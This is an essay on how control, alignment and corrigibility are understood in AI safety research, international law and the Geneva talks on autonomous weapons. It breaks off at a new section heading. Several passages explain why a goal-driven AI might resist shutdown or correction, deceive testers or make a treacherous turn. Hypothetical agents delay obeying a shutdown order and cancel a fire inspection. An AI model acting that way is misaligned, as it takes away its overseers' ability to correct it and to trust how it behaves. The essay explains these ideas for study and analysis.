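# How law and international relations scholars have changed the meaning of control, alignment and corrigibility

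## What the three words mean in AI research, law and international relations

Control, alignment and corrigibility are terms from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Roughly, control means that people can direct or stop a system, alignment means that the system pursues what people want, and corrigibility means that it lets people correct it. Lawyers, diplomats and scholars of war now use the same words about AI in journal articles, statutes, weapons talks and draft treaties. Some took the words from AI research, while others already had their own meanings for them, from the years when courts argued over which armed groups a government controlled and diplomats asked which superpower a country had aligned itself with.

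Whether control is desirable depends on the field. For a company, having control of its AI system is good news. In international law, control over an armed group can make a government responsible for the group's crimes, so governments have good reason to deny having it.

### In AI research

The control problem is the question of how people can keep directing or stopping an AI system more capable than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to it, dividing the possible answers into limiting what a system can do and shaping what it aims at. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the problem in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Russell's version of the problem as ensuring that highly capable systems reliably act on human intentions and interests. On that reading,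 solving alignment would also solve control, which is one reason why even AI researchers do not always separate the two terms.

Alignment is the property of an AI system whose goals and behaviour match what its designers, users or humanity intend or value. These groups may want different things. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey by lawyers and computer scientists, split the subject into a normative problem, what the system should do, and a technical one, how its makers get it to do that. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini typically write down how the system should behave. During training, people and other AI models rate its outputs against that document, and the training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. The results are mixed, and systems still flatter users, state falsehoods and at times conceal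 that they are misaligned. Even if the method worked perfectly, the system would follow a text that a private company wrote, often with little public say, so the normative problem would remain. Kolt and colleagues want law to supply part of the answer, an approach they call legal alignment.

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigibility", and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines it in four parts. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds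 new systems, which must be corrigible too.

The argument that a machine would resist correction does not depend on it having a survival instinct. For an agent that always takes the action with the best expected result, as measured by its current goal, shutdown usually counts as a loss because the agent can do nothing more for that goal once it is off. A change of goal also counts as a loss, since a later version with other aims would do less for the present goal. This is true even if the agent works out that its programmers meant something else, because it acts on the goal they gave it and not on the one they had in mind. Correction is most necessary when developers have specified a goal badly, when a system has drawn the wrong lesson from its training examples, or when the developers have changed their minds.

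Soares and colleagues considered two obvious repairs and rejected both. The first was to penalise deception, but the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The second was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. In their example, a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The paper's attempts to write a corrigible goal as a formula also fell short. This analysis concerns an idealised agent, and experiments are needed to show how far it applies to the AI models that companies train.

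An AI agent can have some of these three properties without the others. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut the costs of running its office, and the agent cancels the yearly fire alarm inspection because it costs money and nobody mentioned safety. This is a failure of alignment because the agent followed the instruction but missed what the company wanted. The office manager notices and tells it to stop. It complies, reinstates the inspection and lists its other cancellations for her to review. The agent is therefore corrigible and under her control, although its goal is wrong.

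Now suppose the agent's goal exactly matches the company's wishes about cost and safety. While the agent is moving the company to a cheaper supplier, the manager misreads a report and tries to switch the agent off. The agent correctly calculates that stopping would waste money, so it delays obeying her until the move is complete. It has the right goal but is not corrigible. Corrigibility exists for cases where the designers left something out of the goal. One could fairly object that the company also values obedience, so the agent was never fully aligned, but this assumes that the designers managed to write obedience into the goal.

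Control can also exist without alignment or corrigibility. Another company runs an agent that has bad goals and would resist correction if it could, but the company gives it read-only access and requires a human to sign off on every payment. Soares and colleagues advised against relying on such restrictions because they thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Other researchers have since made these restrictions a field of study called AI control. They assume that a model may be working against its operators and design safeguards that should hold anyway. A firm can also lose control of a corrigible agent. For example, an agent that would stop as soon as anyone told it to might place four hundred orders a night at a firm where the only employee who read its logs has left, so nobody is checking whether it should be stopped.

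### Older senses in law and diplomacy

Control is an important term in writing on AI, but it is rarely defined. Chin and colleagues complained of this and looked to other fields for definitions. In military writing, control means a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. In management, it is the process by which managers ensure that their staff carry out the intended strategy. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the word in 1948 for regulating a system towards a goal through communication and feedback, and engineers still use a version of that idea. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly than any of these, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It follows that control always belongs to somebody, at some level, and that one group can have it while another has lost it. Alignment becomes only one part of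 control, since an organisation keeps control only if the goals of its parts fit together well enough. The definition is so wide, however, that it counts a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence as having lost some control, a case very different from the superhuman machine that worried Bostrom.

International lawyers needed a narrower test because a finding of control can make a state legally responsible for a wrong. A state clearly answers for its own soldiers and officials. Under Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, it also answers for other people who in fact act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

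In its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice had to decide how much control that takes. The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a force of the contras, who were rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua argued that this support left the contras with no real autonomy, so the United States had to answer for their killings and kidnappings as it would for those of its own troops. The court disagreed, holding that even a decisive part in the funding, training, choice of targets and planning was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

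The judges also distinguished having the power to control from using it. A congressional committee had concluded that the only control the United States could exert over the contras was to cut off their aid. The International Court of Justice accepted that the contras' dependence on aid gave the United States a potential for control, but saw no clear evidence that it had exercised enough control to make them its agents. The court also noted that contra activity reportedly continued after authority for military aid ended in October 1984. The power to cut off aid resembled what AI safety researchers call an off switch, though one of doubtful effect, and the court did not treat having that power as control.

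Thirteen years later, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard for control. In Duško Tadić's appeal, it had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had fought on Yugoslavia's behalf, which would make the war international. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, reproduces the reasoning. For an organised armed group, "overall control" is enough. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as pay for and equip it, but it need not order each operation or choose the targets. The judges reasoned that members of such a group normally follow its chain of command. A lone individual has no such structure, so they still required specific instructions or public approval after the act. In 2001 the tribunal added that forces could be under overall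 control while choosing their own means and tactics. By analogy, a company that assigns an AI agent a goal, helps plan the work and leaves the steps to the agent would probably have overall control of it, but it is much more doubtful that the company would have effective control of any one step.

The International Law Commission thought the two courts disagreed less than they seemed to, because the tribunal was judging individuals and not states. The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test when Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia over genocide. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that the judges held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide through its organs or through people for whose acts it was legally responsible. By twelve votes to three, they held that it had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.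 Influence was enough to create that duty. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped the massacres, only that it had means to try and manifestly did not use them. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing for the looser test where a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose. A group that already wants what its patron wants needs few orders, so alignment can replace control and leave very little evidence.

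"Command and control" is a military term for authority over one's own forces and the means of exercising it. The phrase also appears in the Nicaragua judgment, in connection with a CIA manual that advised the rebels on "neutralizing" local officials. The congressional committee found that senior officials had never read the manual or never heard of it, and blamed a lack of adequate command and control. Arms control means limits on weapons that rival states accept, usually by treaty. Each state keeps command of its own weapons, restrains itself and tries to check that the others do the same. People who come to "AI control" from arms control are likely to think of limits and inspections before a stop button.

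In diplomacy, state alignment means that one state sides with another, with or without a formal alliance, which is a treaty commitment, typically to provide military help. The US Congress used the word this way in a 1985 finding, quoted in the Nicaragua judgment, that Nicaragua "has aligned itself with the Soviet Union". The finding names no treaty of alliance. A government chooses its alignment, can hold to it to varying degrees and can drop it when its interests change. AI designers, by contrast, try to build alignment into a system and want it to last when circumstances change. A system that sided with its makers only while doing so served its own goals would be clearly misaligned, and Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops siding with them.

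Corrigibility has no comparable history in diplomacy. It comes from "corrigible", an uncommon English adjective meaning "able to be corrected", so a lawyer who encounters the term must either learn its technical sense or find a substitute.

### How words travel between fields

A word can be useful to several groups even if each means something different by it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional biologists, amateur naturalists, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired field hands built up a research collection together. These groups had different reasons for caring about California's animals and habitats and did not have to agree on one. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things shared by such groups that are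 flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Groups define a boundary object loosely when they use it together and more precisely when they use it separately.

People who borrow the idea often leave out that Star and Griesemer also credited the museum's success to standard methods. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, set strict rules for collecting and describing specimens, so that an amateur and a professor could value a specimen for different reasons and still handle it the same way. A vague word in a treaty or statute may likewise need an agreed procedure to support it.

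Translators call a word a false friend when it looks familiar in another language but means something different there. English "control" and French *contrôle* are an example, since the French word often means a check or an inspection, and a *contrôleur* on a French train checks tickets. The danger is greater between professions, because everyone may be speaking English. Suppose a treaty obliged states to "maintain control" of their most capable AI systems. An engineer might read this as a duty to build systems that people can stop, and an arms control negotiator as a limit on what a state may build. An international lawyer might wonder whether the state had accepted responsibility for everything the systems do. The parties can work together despite these three readings if they have also agreed on what to report and whom to admit, in which case the phrase is a boundary object. But if each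 delegation is sure that the others accepted its own reading, the phrase is a false friend, and they may not find out until the first dispute.

Star and Griesemer chose not to rank the viewpoints in the museum they studied, and it is sensible to do the same here. A lawyer's use of "control" isn't wrong just because an engineer uses the word differently. A translation distorts when it appears to repeat a claim about what a system does, or what people can do to it, but changes the claim.

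Some scholars have studied the vocabulary of AI governance itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI". It mostly leaves out "aligned AI" and other terms for kinds of AI that people consider desirable, so it is more useful for understanding why words matter in law than for defining the three words themselves. People define terms to build, study or regulate something, and a definition that suits one purpose may not suit another. Courts in many countries also read a legal term in its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts who proposed it meant.

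Maas also describes "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a stand-in for the real concern and the stand-in stops matching it. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". This left a loophole for a Soviet system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export rules defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to raise the figure six times within a decade. A legal duty to keep AI "under control" could likewise leave a loophole or become outdated.

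More recent work is more closely related to the three words. Chin and colleagues do some of the work for "control" that Maas did for the names of AI systems, and Kolt and colleagues provide a glossary of legal terms for computer scientists. The Cairo Review's *AI Governance Glossary* is for general readers, who face jargon that mixes computer science with statecraft.

### Four questions for testing a translation

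Whether a word has kept its meaning on the way from one field to another is easier to judge with four questions in hand.

The object of control or alignment may be the behaviour of one AI model, a single military operation, an armed group as a whole, a stockpile or a government's foreign policy. The Nicaragua and Tadić rulings differ largely on this point, since Nicaragua concerned control of particular operations and Tadić concerned control of the group. The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify who holds the control. A company may have complete control of an AI agent while its customers and its government have none, and a sentence about "humanity" can hide that difference.

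The fields differ on what counts as a failure of control. For AI researchers, control has failed when people can no longer stop or redirect the system. In arms control, a party fails by exceeding a limit, even if its commanders have full control of every weapon. Under the law of state responsibility, a lack of control may not be a failure at all, and proving it may help a government defend itself against a claim.

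Corrigibility is harder for an outsider to check than arms control or a state's control over an armed group. Inspectors can count missile launchers if a state lets them in. The judges in the Nicaragua case had documents, affidavits and press reports, but still could not establish exactly how far the contras depended on Washington. Corrigibility concerns what a system would do if someone tried to correct it. A tester can try this and watch the result, but a system with a reason to deceive its programmers also has a reason to behave well during the test.

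## Human control over weapons in the Geneva talks, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about human control over machines that nobody expects to resist it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. One example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar and then dives into it. The officer who launches it decides where and during what hours it may attack radars, but not which radar it hits or exactly when. The delegates disagree about how much of this decision people must make.

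The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. They date from 2013, when the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations, took over in 2017.

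### The origins of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on the British government's policy on autonomous weapons. The group wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. Its founders came from the campaign against cluster bombs, and it is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

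Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They assumed that hardly anyone would accept a machine that applied force without human control. They also thought that a person who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no real control, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that case. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen. A human was "in the loop" but added very little to the decision. For control to be meaningful, Roff and Moyes wanted predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, time to judge and intervene, and someone to hold accountable.

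The campaign's two main concerns were law and human dignity. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. Campaigners doubted that machines could do this and feared that nobody would be held responsible when they failed. The concern about dignity appeared in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for it. He also asked whether letting robots decide whom to kill was inherently wrong, even if they could one day obey the law and save lives on balance.

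There is no sign that the phrase "meaningful human control" came from AI alignment research. It is a year older than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two years older than the first paper on corrigibility. The dates alone don't rule out an influence, because people had worried about machines with the wrong goals for decades. But Article 36 and Heyns thought a robot was more likely to misunderstand a situation than to disobey, and Heyns would have objected even to a perfectly obedient one. The documented borrowing was by AI researchers from the campaigners. In July 2015, Stuart Russell and thousands of other researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

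### The American formula

The US Department of Defense adopted its formula slightly before Article 36 did. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and, for some types, approval by senior officials. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time its commander intended must break off or request instructions. Under the 2012 version, designers also had to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", where "loss of control" meant that somebody else had gained control of the weapon.

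"Judgment" and "control" imply different kinds of human involvement. An officer can exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target, and then have no way of affecting what happens. Control suggests a lasting connection, though states dispute how long it must last. American officials defended their formula in a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018. They argued that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and a machine sometimes does a task better than a person. Their concern was that machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An AI researcher could read that as a definition of alignment, but nothing in its history suggests that the officials got it from AI researchers.

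For some years the talks avoided choosing between "judgement" and "control". The eleven guiding principles that CCW members endorsed in 2019 use the terms "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction", and mention control only in the military sense of a chain of human command and control. The later phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines the words "appropriate" and "judgement", which Washington favours, with the campaigners' preferred word, "control".

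### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, complained that neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of meaningful human control. They offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on work about free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. Roughly, they argued that a person's way of deciding must be her own and must respond to reasons. If there had been a good reason to act differently, she could have recognised it and, at least in some cases, acted on it. A kleptomaniac who would steal even with a policeman watching lacks that kind of control.

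Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from a person to a system of devices, people and procedures, and drew two necessary conditions from it. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects.

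Suppose a colonel sends a loitering munition to destroy mobile radars in a valley over the next two hours. After an hour, the crew of one radar drives it into the yard of a village clinic. The colonel would accept at once that this is a decisive reason not to strike. But if the munition responds only to radar signals and nobody is watching, tracking fails because no part of the system can act on that reason.

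The system could pass if the munition recognised the clinic and broke off, if an operator saw the video in time and called off the attack, or if the colonel's staff had confined the search to open ground with no buildings. In the last case, a fairly simple weapon would be enough. The system would not pass just because an operator approved a new radar symbol every ten seconds on a screen that doesn't show clinics. This is the Patriot problem again, and it is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put so little weight on whether a human presses the button.

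Suppose the munition hits the clinic. If the colonel had read the test results, knew that the weapon could not recognise buildings and launched it anyway, tracing succeeds even though tracking failed. She understood the weapon and her own part in using it, so she must answer for the result. But perhaps the test engineers knew of the weakness and assumed that the navy would use the weapon only at sea, while the colonel had read in her manual that it avoided protected sites. Each of them then had only part of the understanding that tracing requires, so tracing would fail even if the munition hit only radars in empty fields.

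The tracking condition is close to alignment, since both concern whether a machine's behaviour follows what people care about. But AI researchers usually treat alignment as a property of the AI system, whereas the colonel's staff can satisfy tracking with a map and a time limit. Tracking also refers to relevant moral reasons, so a weapon that faithfully carries out an order to massacre civilians would match its commander's goals but, on the natural reading, fail the condition. Nor does tracking require corrigibility, since a munition that reliably avoids clinics could satisfy the condition even if nobody could recall the munition after launch.

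The word "relevant" largely leaves open whose reasons the system should track when people disagree. The colonel wants the radars destroyed, her government wants no pictures of a burning clinic, and the manufacturer may mostly want to sell munitions. The phrase "what people want" leaves a similar gap in definitions of alignment. Tracking is also as hard to check as corrigibility, because a test range can reproduce only a limited number of situations like the one with the clinic.

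### The case for a vague phrase

Diplomats use constructive ambiguity when they deliberately leave wording open so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof discussed its merits in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She wrote that the drawback of the phrase's broad support was the lack of consensus on what it required. But imprecision has benefits when a rule must win over many governments and survive new technology. A precise rule can go out of date quickly, as the American export rules on fast computers did. Humanitarian law already depends on open standards. Commanders and courts have to apply the rule of proportionality, for example, although no treaty states how many civilian deaths are disproportionate to the destruction of a bridge.

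The phrase also let states discuss something other than the definition of autonomy. A government that would never have accepted a ban could still agree that people should have some control. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

One objection is that agreement on meaningful human control may be worth nothing, because almost no government would oppose the idea and a state can describe whatever it already deploys as meeting the standard. More precise proposals existed, such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five levels of supervision, which range from a person who deliberates before every attack, through one who has a limited time to veto the machine's choice, to no human involvement. A treaty could have set its limit between two of those levels, but governments would then have had to say which of their weapons did not comply.

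Crootof worried that a vague new standard might weaken the old ones, for example if a commander could claim that an attack was lawful because a human had been in control. She argued that no reading of "meaningful human control" should offer less protection than humanitarian law already gives. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned against making the standard too strict. They argued that a definition hardly any weapon in history would have met does not describe a minimum standard.

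I find the case for ambiguity strongest when there is a procedure behind the words.

The museum that Star and Griesemer studied had rules for collecting. The equivalent in Geneva would be a list of things that every state must do before and during an attack, however it defines "control". The drafts contained such a list, and much of the argument in 2026 was about whether it was compulsory.

### The December 2025 draft

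In 2023, CCW members told the expert group to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the full mandate, which adds "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that there would be one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text". In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. However, Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegates at that session were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

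The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that human judgement and control must ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law, and lists measures to that end. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) A human should assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for instance by learning during the operation. Humans should be able to deactivate it in time, or else it should destroy or disable itself.

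Most of this would be familiar to the colonel's staff. Under the draft, they would exercise control largely through planning, using limits on time and place where they might otherwise rely on a human operator. Only the clause on learning comes close to a concern of alignment researchers, that a system may end up pursuing a goal its operators did not set. States only "should" ensure these measures, whereas the draft flatly prohibits using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

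By July 2026 the chair had turned the text into a draft report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, describes the changes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also called for traceability and explainability. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can only guess at its effects, and the ICRC considered such requirements essential to meaningful human control.

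The ICRC also regretted that the July draft dropped a restriction found in earlier versions, which had limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The restriction excluded objects like a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning and an ordinary bus by the afternoon. An autonomous weapon could easily miss that change. The July draft also contained no ban on weapons that target people.

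### "Human judgement and control" becomes "control and human judgment"

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" plainly covers both nouns in the old phrase but only judgment in the new one, so a software limit or a boundary on a map could then count as control.

The delegates treated the change as substantive. Speech recognition software produced the transcript of their debate, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record, so its exact wording may be unreliable. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase "strongly invites" people to read it as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of the controls a lawful attack may need,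 and that human judgment was the critical thing to keep. Portugal had insisted that morning that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, Greece because the rest of the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control, and Canada on the condition that this part stayed. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns.

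Singapore objected to another proposal, which would require that people be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and no operator can intervene usefully in that time. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this reading, people control the attack rather than the machine, so a missile that nobody can recall might still be under control. This is quite different from "control" in AI safety, which concerns the system itself.

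The parties disagreed more openly over whether the listed measures were mandatory. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said that every measure on the list was necessary, though the details would vary. Canada did not believe that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. Here the ambiguity stopped being constructive, because a shared procedure can't give a vague phrase a common meaning if some parties treat its steps as optional.

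### What states adopted in September

On the last afternoon, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A weapon able to kill on its own therefore falls within the description even if its owner uses it only to destroy radars. An exception covers a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but not a category such as "radars", within which the weapon finds its own targets.

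This is nearly the reverse of the Nicaragua case, where the test was the control the United States had actually exercised. A capability test makes it harder for a government to exempt a weapon by promising to use it with restraint, but it may also cover a great deal. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari noted that the adopted paragraph refers to weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required functional integration. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubted it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, in combinations not fixed in advance. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because it might send data to one, and states might then have to review the sensor's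 legality as they would a weapon's.

Turkey's delegate then said that the text's references to "control and human judgment" did not establish new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct human control at every phase of use. Turkey understood "must" in the text to restate obligations that each state already had. It also did not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty. That same week, Panama had described human control as the result of more than ten years of discussion and a way to stop states from crossing a moral red line. Both countries were prepared to join a consensus on the text.

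Like Turkey, the ICRC held that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing law. But the ICRC wanted a new treaty to add specific limits, while Turkey wanted no rules beyond existing law.

The chair then suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a session run past its deadline. That probably explains why EJIL: Talk! dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as these two sources describe it. The wording on control comes from Turkey's statement.

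| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that "is capable of" this, with loss of life as the result |
| Control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
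| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No reference |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word, but those responsible must be able to anticipate and control effects | Neither word, although both were in the July draft |

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a draft U.N. agreement, including the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics and a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The deletions caused an outcry. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the Post's story, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two delegations reportedly worked on the text for about 15 hours,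 with about ten lawyers each, in a closed session with the cameras off. The State Department and Russia's foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions.

Other accounts support most of this. Le Poidevin of Reuters had reported on 4 September, citing two diplomatic sources, that the United States and Russia were proposing late changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, separately named both countries and listed predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics among the deletions. It did not list human verification of targets, and it found that the report still affirms the need for human control and judgment. The December draft contained no rule that a human must verify each target. Its closest provision was the legal assessment by a human, which covers the effects of identifying and selecting targets. The Post's sources may have meant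 that clause or text that delegates added in 2026, so the deletion of human verification is less certain than the others.

On predictability, the deletions returned the text roughly to where the December draft had been. The adopted text no longer states that engineers must build weapons whose behaviour people can foresee. In July, paragraph 32 banned the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and Turkey's statement still listed that paragraph among the provisions with binding language. If the ban survived the overnight deletions, commanders must still be able to foresee what their weapons will do. This would weaken what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because commanders would remain answerable for weapons that designers had no stated duty to make predictable.

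The loss of ethics and of the wider reference to international law affects the concerns that first produced the phrase. Heyns's objection was about dignity, which has its firmest legal basis in human rights law. A text that refers only to humanitarian law can accommodate the legal half of the original case for human control, but it leaves little room for the claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person even when that law would permit the killing.

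According to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, several provisions in the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 resemble text that the United States reportedly helped to delete, including reliance on human judgment in checking autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September. American negotiators may have wanted to keep such provisions out of an international standard, which a president could not rewrite as he can a domestic policy.

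A person's approval can also keep a system outside paragraph 25, which concerns weapons that act "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Post reported that American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If officers approved those strikes, the software was not an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, however little time they had for each one. A duty to review targets would have been most useful in cases like this one and the Patriot crew's, where a person is present but may contribute nothing.

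### The November mandate

Human Rights Watch thought even the weakened text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and counted 76 states in favour of starting them, 70 of them members of the CCW. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the members instead decided on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

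In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. The supporters' proposal for a binding protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The resulting mandate is to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and it does not settle whether that instrument will be legally binding.

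Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to go elsewhere. Campaigners and sympathetic governments had left the CCW before, to conclude the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could define human control as precisely as its supporters liked and make the list of measures compulsory, but the states that wanted the phrase left open would then have no reason to sign it.

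## How a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration entered European and American law

A phrase about control of AI went from the Bletchley Declaration into European legislation in less than eight months. American lawmakers expressed the same concern in their own words. In Geneva, governments have spent more than a decade on a less clumsy phrase, about human control of weapons, and still disagree about what it requires.

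### From the summit to recital 110

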